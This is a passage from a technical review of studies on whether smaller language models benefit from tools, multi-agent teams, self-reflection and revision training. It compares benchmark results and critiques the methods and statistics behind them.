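| Single agent with tools | 4.85 | 79.9% | 8,040 |
| Supervisor and specialists | 0.36 | 72.0% | 14,618 |

The single agent did best overall, though direct answers were competitive for classification. Adding a supervisor nearly doubled token use and eliminated most of the gain. The quality score averages normalised improvements across very different tasks, so the ranking is more meaningful than the scores themselves.

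Models under 3 billion parameters often wrote tool calls that the system couldn't read, and agents built on Gemma 3 270M failed to run on most tasks. Agents therefore need a minimum ability to format tool calls, which is a different skill from reasoning or self-critique. This minimum doesn't match a clean size cutoff, since Qwen2.5-0.5B was among the models with the largest relative gains from the single agent.

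Wang points out that the agents were also instructed to reason step by step, while the models answering directly were not. Some of the gain may therefore come from chain-of-thought reasoning alone. The agents also used more than three times as many tokens, and the study has no voting baseline that uses the same number.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested the effects of tools and reasoning separately. They ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. "Thinking" in the table means the model reasoned at length before acting.

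| Model | Neither | Thinking only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.8% | 8.5% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.1% | 11.5% | 20.6% | 23.0% |

On GAIA, tools added 10 to 13 points for the 8B model and about 12 for the 32B model. The 8B model with tools easily beat the 32B model without them. This is good evidence that an 8B model can use real feedback, although tools are especially helpful on GAIA because many of its answers are on web pages or in files.

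Tools lowered accuracy on the science questions of GPQA. The 8B model lost 5.0 points without thinking and 4.5 with it, while the 32B model lost 6.5 points without thinking and 1.0 with it. Żywot and colleagues think that search results displaced correct knowledge. If so, thinking may have helped the larger model ignore bad results more than it helped the smaller one.

They also tested an orchestrator that handed searches, coding and file reading to separate agents. When the 8B orchestrator didn't think, the system scored 12.7% on GAIA, below the 15.2% of a single agent with tools, which agrees with Wang's result. When it did think, the system scored 23.0%, the same as the 32B single agent. That is only about two questions more than the 8B single agent, but on AIME, a mathematics competition, the system led by 55% to 40%.

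The thinking orchestrator scored the same on GAIA with 1.7B helpers as with 8B ones. With thinking turned off, switching from 8B to 1.7B helpers reduced its score from 12.7% to 7.9%. So a 1.7B model can be good enough for well-chosen subtasks, even if it couldn't plan the whole job.

### Retries and reflection

AppWorld is a simulated environment of nine apps in which an agent writes code to complete everyday digital tasks. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, found that Qwen3-8B often lost login details, called the apps incorrectly and repeated the same mistake. To address this, they gave the model two extra roles. The summariser shortened the history while keeping details such as passwords. The corrector saw the code, the error and the relevant documentation, but not the conversation that led to the mistake.

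With the scaffold, the full model solved 15 of 168 tasks (8.9%), up from 9 (5.4%). A compressed version rose from 3.0% to 5.9%. The success rates by difficulty imply that all 15 tasks solved by the full model were among the 57 easiest, so the scaffold made the model more reliable on work it could sometimes do already. The gain of six tasks is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

McClendon and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same model, without their scaffold, averaged 15.0% per attempt and solved 32.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. They attribute the difference from their own 5.4% baseline to the number of attempts, but repeating a task doesn't raise the average success rate per attempt. Something else, perhaps their tight limit on context or the lack of randomness in the model's outputs, seems to have lowered the model's success rate by more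 than the scaffold raised it.

The rise from 15.0% to 32.9% also shows how much plain retries can achieve when something recognises a success. Reflexion's gains are therefore hard to interpret, because it combines retries with written notes about earlier failures.

*Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new training method with Reflexion on household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld) and questions that need a search engine (SearchQA).

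| Benchmark and model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 66.1% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B | 69.5% | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 17.8% | 20.9% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-14B | 13.6% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 37.1% | 41.3% |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-14B | 36.9% | 38.1% | 43.6% |

The 8B model clearly gained, and neither size had a consistent advantage. (The paper elsewhere gives 62.9% for a single attempt by the 8B model on ALFWorld, so a difference of three points may be noise.)

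Zhou and colleagues don't report results for an agent that retries with an empty memory. Assuming the agent retried only the ALFWorld tasks it had failed, the 8B model solved 29% of them on the second attempt and 20% of the remainder on the third. It would have solved some of these without its reflections, so we can't tell how much they added. The results show that a small model can gain from interacting repeatedly with an environment, but not that it learns from its own criticism.

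### The case for a peak in the middle

Gray, Yotam and Udrea (2025), in *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation*, found that replacing a fixed workflow with an agent helped a middle-sized model most. They had three Qwen3 models translate 42 signal-processing functions from MATLAB into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. The baseline workflow already repaired code in a set loop, using a compiler and long expert instructions. The agent had a short prompt and chose when to compile, look up examples or have a clean copy of itself rewrite the code.

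Each pair of figures compares the fixed loop with the agent.

| Model | Code reaches simulation | Code passes the final test |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.5% → 90.7% | 18.3% → 23.2% |
| 30B | 72.1% → 95.3% | 33.5% → 42.1% |
| 235B | 100% → 100% | 53.5% → 55.8% |

The 30B model gained most in final success, with 8.6 points against 4.9 and 2.3 for the other two models. The 8B model gained most in getting code as far as the simulator, while the largest model had no compilation problems left to fix. The model with the largest gain in code reaching the simulator did not have the largest gain in final success because code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. At 8B, about one in six of the extra functions that reached simulation led to an extra success, compared with more than one in three at 30B.

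This could plausibly produce a peak, and it matches the earlier formula for re-solving flagged answers, $a(1-a)(T-F)$, which peaks at 50% accuracy if the critic's quality stays constant. Where a model falls relative to the peak then depends on how hard the task is for it, so a 30B model could have middling accuracy on one task and near-top accuracy on another.

This experiment is weak evidence that the gains peak at 30B. Each function is worth about 2.4 points, so the gains are roughly two functions at 8B, three or four at 30B and one at 235B.

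The scaffold's details mattered more than whether one was used. When Gray and colleagues added retrieved examples to every prompt in the fixed loop, final success fell by 1.4 points at 8B and 14 points at 30B, but rose by 4.6 points at 235B. They suggest that large models can ignore irrelevant examples, while smaller ones get distracted. That doesn't explain why success fell so much more at 30B than at 8B, although the 8B model had a lower success rate to begin with.

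### The saturation threshold

Other trials test whether adding more agents improves on a single agent that already has tools. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, a 2026 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They ran 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software repair, and kept the tools, prompts and compute budgets constant.

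The preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that a single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. If a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, the *saturation threshold*, adding agents tends to lower performance. In further tests on software and terminal tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 configurations (94%).

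The threshold comes from a regression. With $z$ as the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z.$$

This reaches zero at $z \approx 0.17$, which corresponds to about 45% accuracy. The formula has no separate term for each benchmark, although results varied widely between them. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On a planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

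Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, give several reasons for caution about the threshold from Kim and colleagues. The term behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant after a correction for related observations. The 16 validation configurations had only 20 tasks each, and the comparison used the best of the four teams. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and do not claim that it is universal.

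Yang and Shi also show how a false threshold can arise when researchers plot a gain against the baseline used to calculate it. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45%, but by chance the single agent scores 35% on one set of 20 tasks and 55% on another. If the team scores 45% on both sets, it seems to gain 10 points when the single agent is weak and lose 10 when it is strong.

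If the true slope is $\beta$ and a share $\lambda$ of the variation in baseline scores reflects real differences in ability, the fitted slope approaches

$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda).$$

With no true relationship and one-fifth noise, the slope would be −0.2. Kim and colleagues' regression modelled performance instead of the gain, so this doesn't refute their findings. But a short validation would tend to favour the rule if it used the same single-agent runs to classify a configuration and to calculate its gain.

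Yang and Shi tested the rule in a new setting by simulating customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's main technical checks, and about the same in the other.

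The rule predicted a gain in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, but the team lost 13 points in one and 22 in the other. Without a token limit, the 22-point loss disappeared, but the team used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent.

This result counts against using 45% as a general rule, but the agent team had a serious handicap. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to records, the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi raised this to 72% with a fix in a small trial, but they didn't rerun the full experiment. A better agent team might have improved results instead of lowering them.

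### A stronger model that gained more

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. The experiment used three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second had a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the work back. The third wrote a complete plan and passed it to an executor.

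The table gives accuracy on the harder Level 2 questions. A software fault interrupted some of the Claude runs. Where there are two figures, the first counts those runs as wrong and the second excludes them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43–51% | 22–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62–74% | 60–71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70–84% | 66–82% |
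| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The scaffold raised Opus's accuracy by 28 points excluding the interrupted runs, or by 14 points counting them as failures. The 28-point figure may be too high if the interruptions mostly affected long runs on difficult questions. By either measure, Opus gained more than Haiku from the planner and rater. Opus also started well above 45% accuracy, a level at which adding agents is inadvisable under the saturation rule.

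The result doesn't show that stronger models generally gain more, since GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score and barely changed. On the easier Level 1 questions, excluding interrupted runs, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank as Starace had predicted, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

The comparison with ReAct also mixes the effect of the scaffold with the effect of the tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing those two, which had the same tools, gives a different result. At Level 2, Haiku scored 20 to 26 points higher with the rater than with the fixed plan, while Opus scored only 1 to 4 points higher. At Level 1, Haiku's accuracy fell from 45.9% with ReAct to 22.6% with the fixed plan.

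So the choice between scaffolds with equal tools affected Haiku more than any other model tested. Haiku may have needed the chance to revise a poor plan, though the experiment didn't test this. It is a weak model in this group, but it may not be a small one, because Anthropic hasn't published its size. Starace turned off long reasoning for every model. Żywot and colleagues found that reasoning made a big difference to an orchestrator, so the pattern could change with long reasoning turned on.

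### Can a lower and an upper limit both hold?

A method can fail on both weak and strong models, for different reasons. Its failure on strong models can be explained without a special theory of them. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that the accuracy limit for repeated self-revision, $r/(r+d)$, also applies to agents that read each other's answers, if the rate of correcting wrong answers ($r$) and the rate of spoiling right ones ($d$) stay fixed. Discussion then lowers any accuracy that starts above the limit. A threshold of 45% would follow if $r$ were about 0.8 times $d$. Another task or team would have different rates and so a different threshold.

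The lower limit arises because a weak model may be unable to do the work the scaffold gives it. Wang's smallest models failed to write valid tool calls. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models with 7 and 8 billion parameters got steadily worse as the number of agents grew, and the paper suggests that models need a minimum capability to work in a team. But in *MECoBench* (2026), where agents act together in a simulated physical environment, Qwen3-VL-8B improved with up to three agents and declined with more. A lower limit for teams therefore can't be a fixed number of parameters either.

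The same model can be strong at a task and weak at running a scaffold. Qwen3.5-4B solved 94.7% of Yang and Shi's telecoms tasks alone, far above the saturation threshold. As the planner in a team, it wrote plans that the system couldn't read 56% of the time, and success fell to 23.3%. It would have had little room to gain even with perfect formatting. (Bad formatting wasn't the whole problem, because Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% to 10.7% on the same tasks with only 6% of its plans unreadable.)

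Starace's comparison of ReAct with the planner and rater seems consistent with both limits. Excluding interrupted runs, the models that started at 31%, 52%, 56%, 69% and 76% gained 19, 22, 28, 6 and 2 points, respectively. But the first three are all Claude models and the last two are not, so a difference between model families could also produce this pattern. Counting the interrupted runs as failures also makes the peak in gains much flatter.

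Much of the disagreement between the trials comes from their different baselines. Wang compared agents with direct answers, so the measured gain included the benefit of having tools at all. Gray and colleagues' baseline already had a compiler, and Kim and colleagues gave single agents the same tools as the teams. A small model could gain a great deal from its first tool and still gain nothing from a second agent.

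How much another agent can contribute depends on the task. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents start with the same evidence and get no outside feedback, discussion can't add information about the answer. It can only help them use the information they have. Agents that search different sources or act in different places can add new information if they report it accurately. A planning game offers less opportunity for this because each step depends on the ones before it.

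Which model seems to gain more can depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting success rate. On *MECoBench* tasks with seven objects, collaboration raised the success rate from 7.7% to 15.4% for the 8B model and from 38.5% to 75.0% for the 32B model. Both rates roughly doubled, but the 32B model gained almost five times as many percentage points.

Most of these trials also don't compare the agent system with repeated sampling at equal compute, and doing so could eliminate some of the gains. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the team no longer led when the single agent could draw several samples.

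## Whether training can lower the minimum

If a small model gains nothing from revising its answers but starts to gain after more training at the same size, its parameter count wasn't the only obstacle. Meta's Code World Model, for example, gained from simulating its programs only after extra training.

Several groups have trained models to revise their answers. Accuracy usually rises a lot, but mostly because the first answers improve. To tell whether training has lowered the minimum for revision, we have to measure how much accuracy improves from the first answer to the second.

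### Imitating corrections

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to reproduce example texts. Examples that teach self-correction each contain a question, a wrong answer and a corrected answer. The corrected answers can come from a stronger model or from the model's own successful attempts.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own attempts. Google hasn't published the model's size, and it is probably not small. One set of examples contained only the model's successful corrections. Another paired wrong answers with right ones to the same question. The researchers also added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The table gives results on 500 MATH problems, as percentages of all problems. SCoRe,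 in the last row, is the researchers' own method.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
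| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

In the fifth row, no answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model had learned to repeat its first answer, probably because copying an answer is easier to learn than judging it. The other imitation-trained models also made few edits, and often none. Training only on successful corrections didn't help, and the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. In the third and fourth rows, the second answers look much better than the untrained model's, but mainly because the model changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones.

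Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and afterwards it makes different ones. As training on the paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Likewise, Gemini 1.0 Pro learned to repair more of another model's faulty programs (59.8%, up from 47.3%), but revising its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

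### Rewarding a better second answer

In reinforcement learning, the model writes both answers itself, so it practises on its current mistakes. Training checks the answers against the answer key and makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model needs the answer key only during training.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't stop a model from learning to repeat its first answer instead of correcting it. On the training problems, a model earns the same full reward for getting the first answer right and repeating it as for correcting a wrong one. When Kumar and colleagues tried this kind of training, the first and second answers both improved, but the difference between them did not grow.

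SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress,

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A repair earns $\alpha$, damage costs $\alpha$, and repeating an answer earns no bonus. Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

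Revision lowered the model's MATH score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after, an improvement of 15.6 points. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounted for 14.4 of those points, and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2. The share of right answers that revision made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

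The programming result is better evidence that a model can learn to correct its own answers. After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's first answers on HumanEval were about as accurate as before (52.4%, against 53.7%), but revision raised its score by 12.2 points instead of 3.0, and it fixed nearly twice as many wrong answers.

SCoRe also outperformed voting over independent answers when both methods generated 32 answers per maths problem. Voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points over a single answer, while drawing 16 answers and revising each before the vote raised it by 10.5 points.

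### Teaching a 7B model to combine drafts

Imitation can work when the examples come from a stronger model. In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B write four solutions to a problem, read them all, and write a final one, a method they call Generative Self-Refinement. Before training, the final answers scored an average of 39.4% over five maths benchmarks, the same as a vote over the four drafts.

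They then fine-tuned the model on 368,000 examples. Half were ordinary solutions by larger reasoning models. For the other half, QwQ-32B read four drafts by the 7B model and wrote a better solution.

Accuracy after combining the drafts rose 34 points to 73.6%. But the accuracy of a single answer also rose, from 35.9% to 64.3%, and a vote over four answers now scored 70.5%. Combining the drafts therefore scored 3.1 points higher than that vote, and 2.5 points higher than a vote over five, which uses the same number of solutions as combining.

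A smaller experiment better tests whether the model learned to refine. The researchers trained the model on 20,000 examples of different kinds and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Training examples | Single answer | After combining four drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary solutions | 38.3% | 44.3% |
| Refinements | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% |

Training on the mixture gave about the same single-answer accuracy as training on ordinary solutions, but the combined answers were 7 points more accurate. On AIME 2025, they were 3 points more accurate. So the refinement examples taught the model something besides better problem-solving.

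The paper reports that the model found the right answer in 16 of the 272 AIME 2024 cases (5.9%) where all four drafts were wrong. Voting among the drafts could never do this, but a fresh attempt sometimes would, and the paper doesn't compare the model's results with fresh attempts.

Its counts allow a rough one. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a problem and $q = 1-p$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over problems. Of 960 trials, 272 had no right draft, 128 had one and 144 had two, so $\mathbb{E}[q^4] \approx 0.283$, $\mathbb{E}[pq^3] \approx 0.033$ and $\mathbb{E}[p^2q^2] \approx 0.025$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after four wrong drafts is

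$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[pq^4]}{\mathbb{E}[q^4]} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[pq^3]^2}{\mathbb{E}[q^4]\,\big(\mathbb{E}[pq^3]+\mathbb{E}[p^2q^2]\big)} \approx 6.7\%.$$

Across all five benchmarks, the same calculation predicts at least 190 successes from fresh attempts, while the model had 177 after reading four wrong drafts. These results give no evidence that reading the drafts was better than starting again.

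When one of the drafts was right, the model answered correctly 60.2% of the time on AIME 2024, compared with 18.8% for voting and, by the same kind of estimate, at most 43% for a fresh attempt. It had apparently learned to recognise a correct draft that the others outvoted.

The skill of combining drafts carried over to logic puzzles, although all the training was on maths. In relative terms, combining drafts was 7.6% worse than voting before training and 7.2% better afterwards.

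Wang and colleagues also report that, without training, the gain over voting grows at around 14 billion parameters, but their figures for the 14B model don't fit this well. On the two AIME sets, the untrained 14B model averaged 0.8 points worse than voting, while the untrained 7B model averaged 0.3 points better. After training, the 7B model beat voting by 5.5 points on these sets, compared with 1.2 for its 32B teacher. If this method has a minimum model size, training moved a 7B model past it.

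### A 4B model that practises debugging

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained two 4-billion-parameter reasoning models on competitive programming. Their loop runs each program on the problem's example tests. If a test fails, the loop returns the failure to the model for another attempt. If all of them pass, it prompts the model to recheck the program anyway, because the program may still fail hidden tests. The loop stops after eight passing programs in a row or 16 attempts in total.

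The researchers trained the model on 4,500 problems and about 4,200 revision exercises, each containing one of the model's earlier programs and feedback on it. If a program passes $k$ of $n$ tests before its first failure, the reward is $(k/n)^2$, so a program that fails halfway through the tests earns a quarter of the full reward.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-2507, the stronger of the two models, solved on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

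| Training | v5, one attempt | v5, with loop | v6, one attempt | v6, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 62.1 |
| Problems only | 67.0 | 72.9 | 58.0 | 63.8 |
| Problems and revision exercises | 70.4 | 76.0 | 61.6 | 67.8 |

The untrained model already gained 8.6 points from the loop on v5 and 6.9 on v6, so it was already above any minimum. After the full training, the gains were 5.6 and 6.3 points. Because the trained model left fewer and probably harder problems unsolved on its first attempt, a fairer measure is the share of first-attempt failures that the loop removed. That share fell from 23% to 19% on v5 and rose from 15% to 16% on v6, so by this measure revision did not clearly improve.

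Practising revision improved the first attempt by about 3.5 points compared with training on problems only. Part of that gain may come from having almost twice as many training examples. The model also began to write 17,600 tokens per round instead of 10,300, so it may have learned to do some debugging before submitting.

The loop rarely made a correct program wrong. On v6, a round of revision did so 0.5% of the time with this model and 1.1% with the older Qwen3-4B. Over the whole loop, this spoiled about 2% of problems. Fu and colleagues give these rates only for the trained models, so we can't tell whether training lowered them.

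They also compared the loop with drawing 16 independent programs and submitting one at random from those that passed the example tests. The trained model scored 1.9 points higher with the loop on v5 and 3.7 points higher on v6, and the loop took about a quarter of the time. This is good evidence that a 4B model can gain more from revision than from repeated sampling when it has real test results.

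The evidence that the skill transfers to maths is weaker. Repeated rechecking without any tests raised the trained Qwen3-4B's scores by 7 to 8 points on three years of AIME problems, but Fu and colleagues didn't run the untrained model through the same loop. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an untrained Qwen3-4B also improved when it was given its previous solution and solved the problem again, so the model may have had the ability before training.

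### Learning from notes written in hindsight

Self-Reflective Policy Optimization uses reflection only during training. After an attempt, the model is told whether it succeeded and writes two to five short notes on what went wrong or right. It then makes a new attempt without the notes. A copy of the same model, given the notes, scores every token of this attempt, and training makes the tokens that the copy scores higher more likely.

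*SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 45.0% to 73.3%, compared with 68.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. These scores are for first answers, so the gain reflects better problem-solving rather than better revision.

The paper reports that each round of self-refinement added an average of 1.8 points after SRPO, 1.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.9 after supervised training. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 1.8 and 0.9 points is about a quarter of a problem. The 0.9 figure also conflicts with the paper's detailed results, in which three rounds of Self-Refine raised the supervised model from 45.0% to 65.0%. If those results are right, revision helped the model far more before SRPO than after it.

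### Revising in the middle of an answer

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise while still reasoning. The model can open a marked passage at any point, reconsider what it has written, and continue from there. During training, another language model grades the result against several ordinary answers to the same question. The reward for revising is 1 if the answer is clearly better than their average, −1 if it is clearly worse, and −0.5 if there is little difference.

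The training data were about 40,000 general questions. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, including maths, science, common sense and summarising.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Prompt to revise while reasoning | 40.2 | 51.4 |
| Imitation of such revisions | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| SCoRe | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| Self-Refine, no training | 57.5 | 65.0 |
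| Reinforcement learning with the comparison reward | 61.7 | 69.1 |

Training the same 8B model by imitation lowered its average by 8 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 8. The reward also had to be specific to useful revisions. When Han and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for every revision, its average was 56.2, almost the same as without training.

The gains extend beyond the training questions, but we can't tell how much comes from revision because there is no separate first answer to compare. The paper reports that the method corrected 235 of 267 wrong answers, but those answers came from the original model, so the count includes every question the trained model got right from the start. A repair rate of 88% would also be hard to reconcile with an average gain of 6 to 8 points. Self-Refine gave Qwen3-8B half of that gain without any training.

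### Reflection before any of this training

Some ability to reflect appears as early as pretraining, when a model is only learning to predict text. For *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 copies of the OLMo-2 models, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy worked solutions with wrong answers, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. The researchers had planted mistakes in some of the solutions, and others were the model's own failed attempts.

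The researchers tested each model copy on six sets of questions, for 240 combinations of copy and set. In 231 of them, the model recovered from at least one planted mistake, and in 154 it recovered from at least one of its own. This standard is easy to meet, because one success among dozens or thousands of questions is enough, and the researchers counted any right answer as reflection even if the model never mentioned a mistake.

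With more pretraining, the models recovered from planted mistakes more often, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 between accuracy and the logarithm of compute. For the models' own mistakes, the correlation was only 0.26 on GSM8K and 0.09 on trivia, but they became steadily more likely to state that something was wrong (0.75 and 0.73). So they learned to point out their errors well before they could fix many of them. The test was hard because it included only questions that every copy of that size had answered wrongly.

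The researchers suggest that a model needs some critical level of this early reflection before later training can turn it into a good reasoner. They didn't test this, because they gave none of the models later training.

### A new skill or an old one?

Most of the evidence suggests that training strengthens an ability the model already has. Gemini already repaired about one in ten of its errors before SCoRe training, and Qwen3-4B-2507 gained from the debugging loop before RefineRL training. In SRPO, the teacher was the same model with notes about its own attempts, and it worked about as well as a 72-billion-parameter teacher (73.3% against 72.5%).

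The models seem to learn when to change an answer. SCoRe's gain on MATH came almost entirely from leaving correct answers unchanged, and Wang and colleagues' model learned to trust a draft that the others outvoted. Neither prompting nor much better problem-solving brought out the skill of trusting an outvoted draft in the untrained 7B model, so this skill is the best candidate for one that training created. But the untrained model may already have had some ability to tell good drafts from bad ones and made little use of it.

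If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model can already do, it should also require a minimum level of ability, because it can only reward repairs that the model sometimes makes. Fu and colleagues had a mild form of this problem: their model rarely fixed a faulty program without a failed test to guide it, so they left most such exercises out of the training data. When they rewarded the model only for passing every test, training raised first-attempt accuracy by less than 2 points and did not improve the results of the loop. Partial credit solved the problem for a 4B model, but a much weaker model might not earn even partial credit.

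Imitating a stronger model avoids this limit because the examples already contain the repairs. But imitation can't easily teach a model all the knowledge it needs to make its own repairs. Liu and colleagues examined the reflections that had failed to help and found that 23% concerned problems requiring knowledge the model didn't have.

There is little direct evidence about very small models. SRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 38.2% to 52.3% on AIME 2024, and SRPO's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was larger at that size than at 32 billion (7.8 points against 3.8). This gives no sign of a minimum for learning to solve problems, but the paper doesn't report how well the 1.5B model revised its answers. Han and colleagues found that SCoRe hurt Qwen2.5-7B but helped Qwen3-8B, which could indicate a minimum that depends more on ability than on size. It could also mean that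 SCoRe, which was designed for maths and code, is poorly suited to open-ended questions. In the experiments that measured revision separately from the first answer, the smallest trained models had 4 billion parameters, and at least one of them could already revise.

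## What this means for running weaker models with more computation

Most people can't retrain the language model they use, but they can choose how to run it. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues compared ways of running seven commercial models at Amazon Web Services, four Amazon Nova models and three Anthropic Claude models. Each model answered a question, then reflected on its answer and updated it if necessary, for one or three rounds.

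On 100 problems from MATH-500, every model improved. After one round, Nova Micro rose from 22% to 71% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 74% to 86%. Two more rounds added only 1 or 2 points.

Better reasoning probably doesn't explain all of Nova Micro's gain. Its starting score was half what Qwen2.5-1.5B scored with a single answer in Mirzaei's experiment. In a second analysis, Nova Micro started at 30%, corrected 48.6% of its wrong answers and made none of its right answers wrong. First answers that skipped the working, or that the grading program couldn't read, would produce the same pattern.

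Results on other tasks were mixed. Reflection lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at writing database queries by about 5%, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved steadily. It also lowered the translation scores of three of the four Nova models. But when the models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, reflection raised Nova Micro's accuracy from 85% to 95%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at an eighteenth of the cost.

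The fashion retailer Zalando tried reflection on 102 marketing texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet adapted each from English for Germany, France and Spain, then revised it once after a language model had compared the draft with Zalando's style guides. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the judge, rated the German version at least as good as a human copywriter's 47% of the time, up from 38% before the revision. The French and Spanish figures rose by only 1 point each. Butler and colleagues suggest that German had the most to gain because its rules are harder. The German gain is only about nine texts, though, and because the same model wrote and judged them, the revision may partly have moved the text towards wording that the model rates highly.

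### What it costs to match a larger model

Butler and colleagues left voting for future work, so their study can't show whether reflection was the best use of the extra calls. It also doesn't show whether a small model with many calls uses less computation than a larger model with one. Mirzaei's token counts for MATH-500 allow a rough estimate, if computation is measured as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of generated tokens.

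| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Cost relative to one 7B answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one answer | 67.9% | 536 | 1 |
| 3B, one answer | 55.7% | 550 | 0.4 |
| 3B, vote over 16 | 69.3% | 8,803 | 7.0 |
| 1.5B, one answer | 44.1% | 540 | 0.2 |
| 1.5B, vote over 16 | 55.8% | 8,636 | 3.5 |

With 16 samples, the 3B model matched the 7B model and the 1.5B model matched the 3B model, but each used seven or eight times as much computation as a single answer from the larger model. With about five samples, the 3B model still used twice as much computation as one 7B answer and scored only 63.7%. On the easier GSM8K problems, 16 samples from the 3B model took about seven times as much computation as one 7B answer and scored a point lower.

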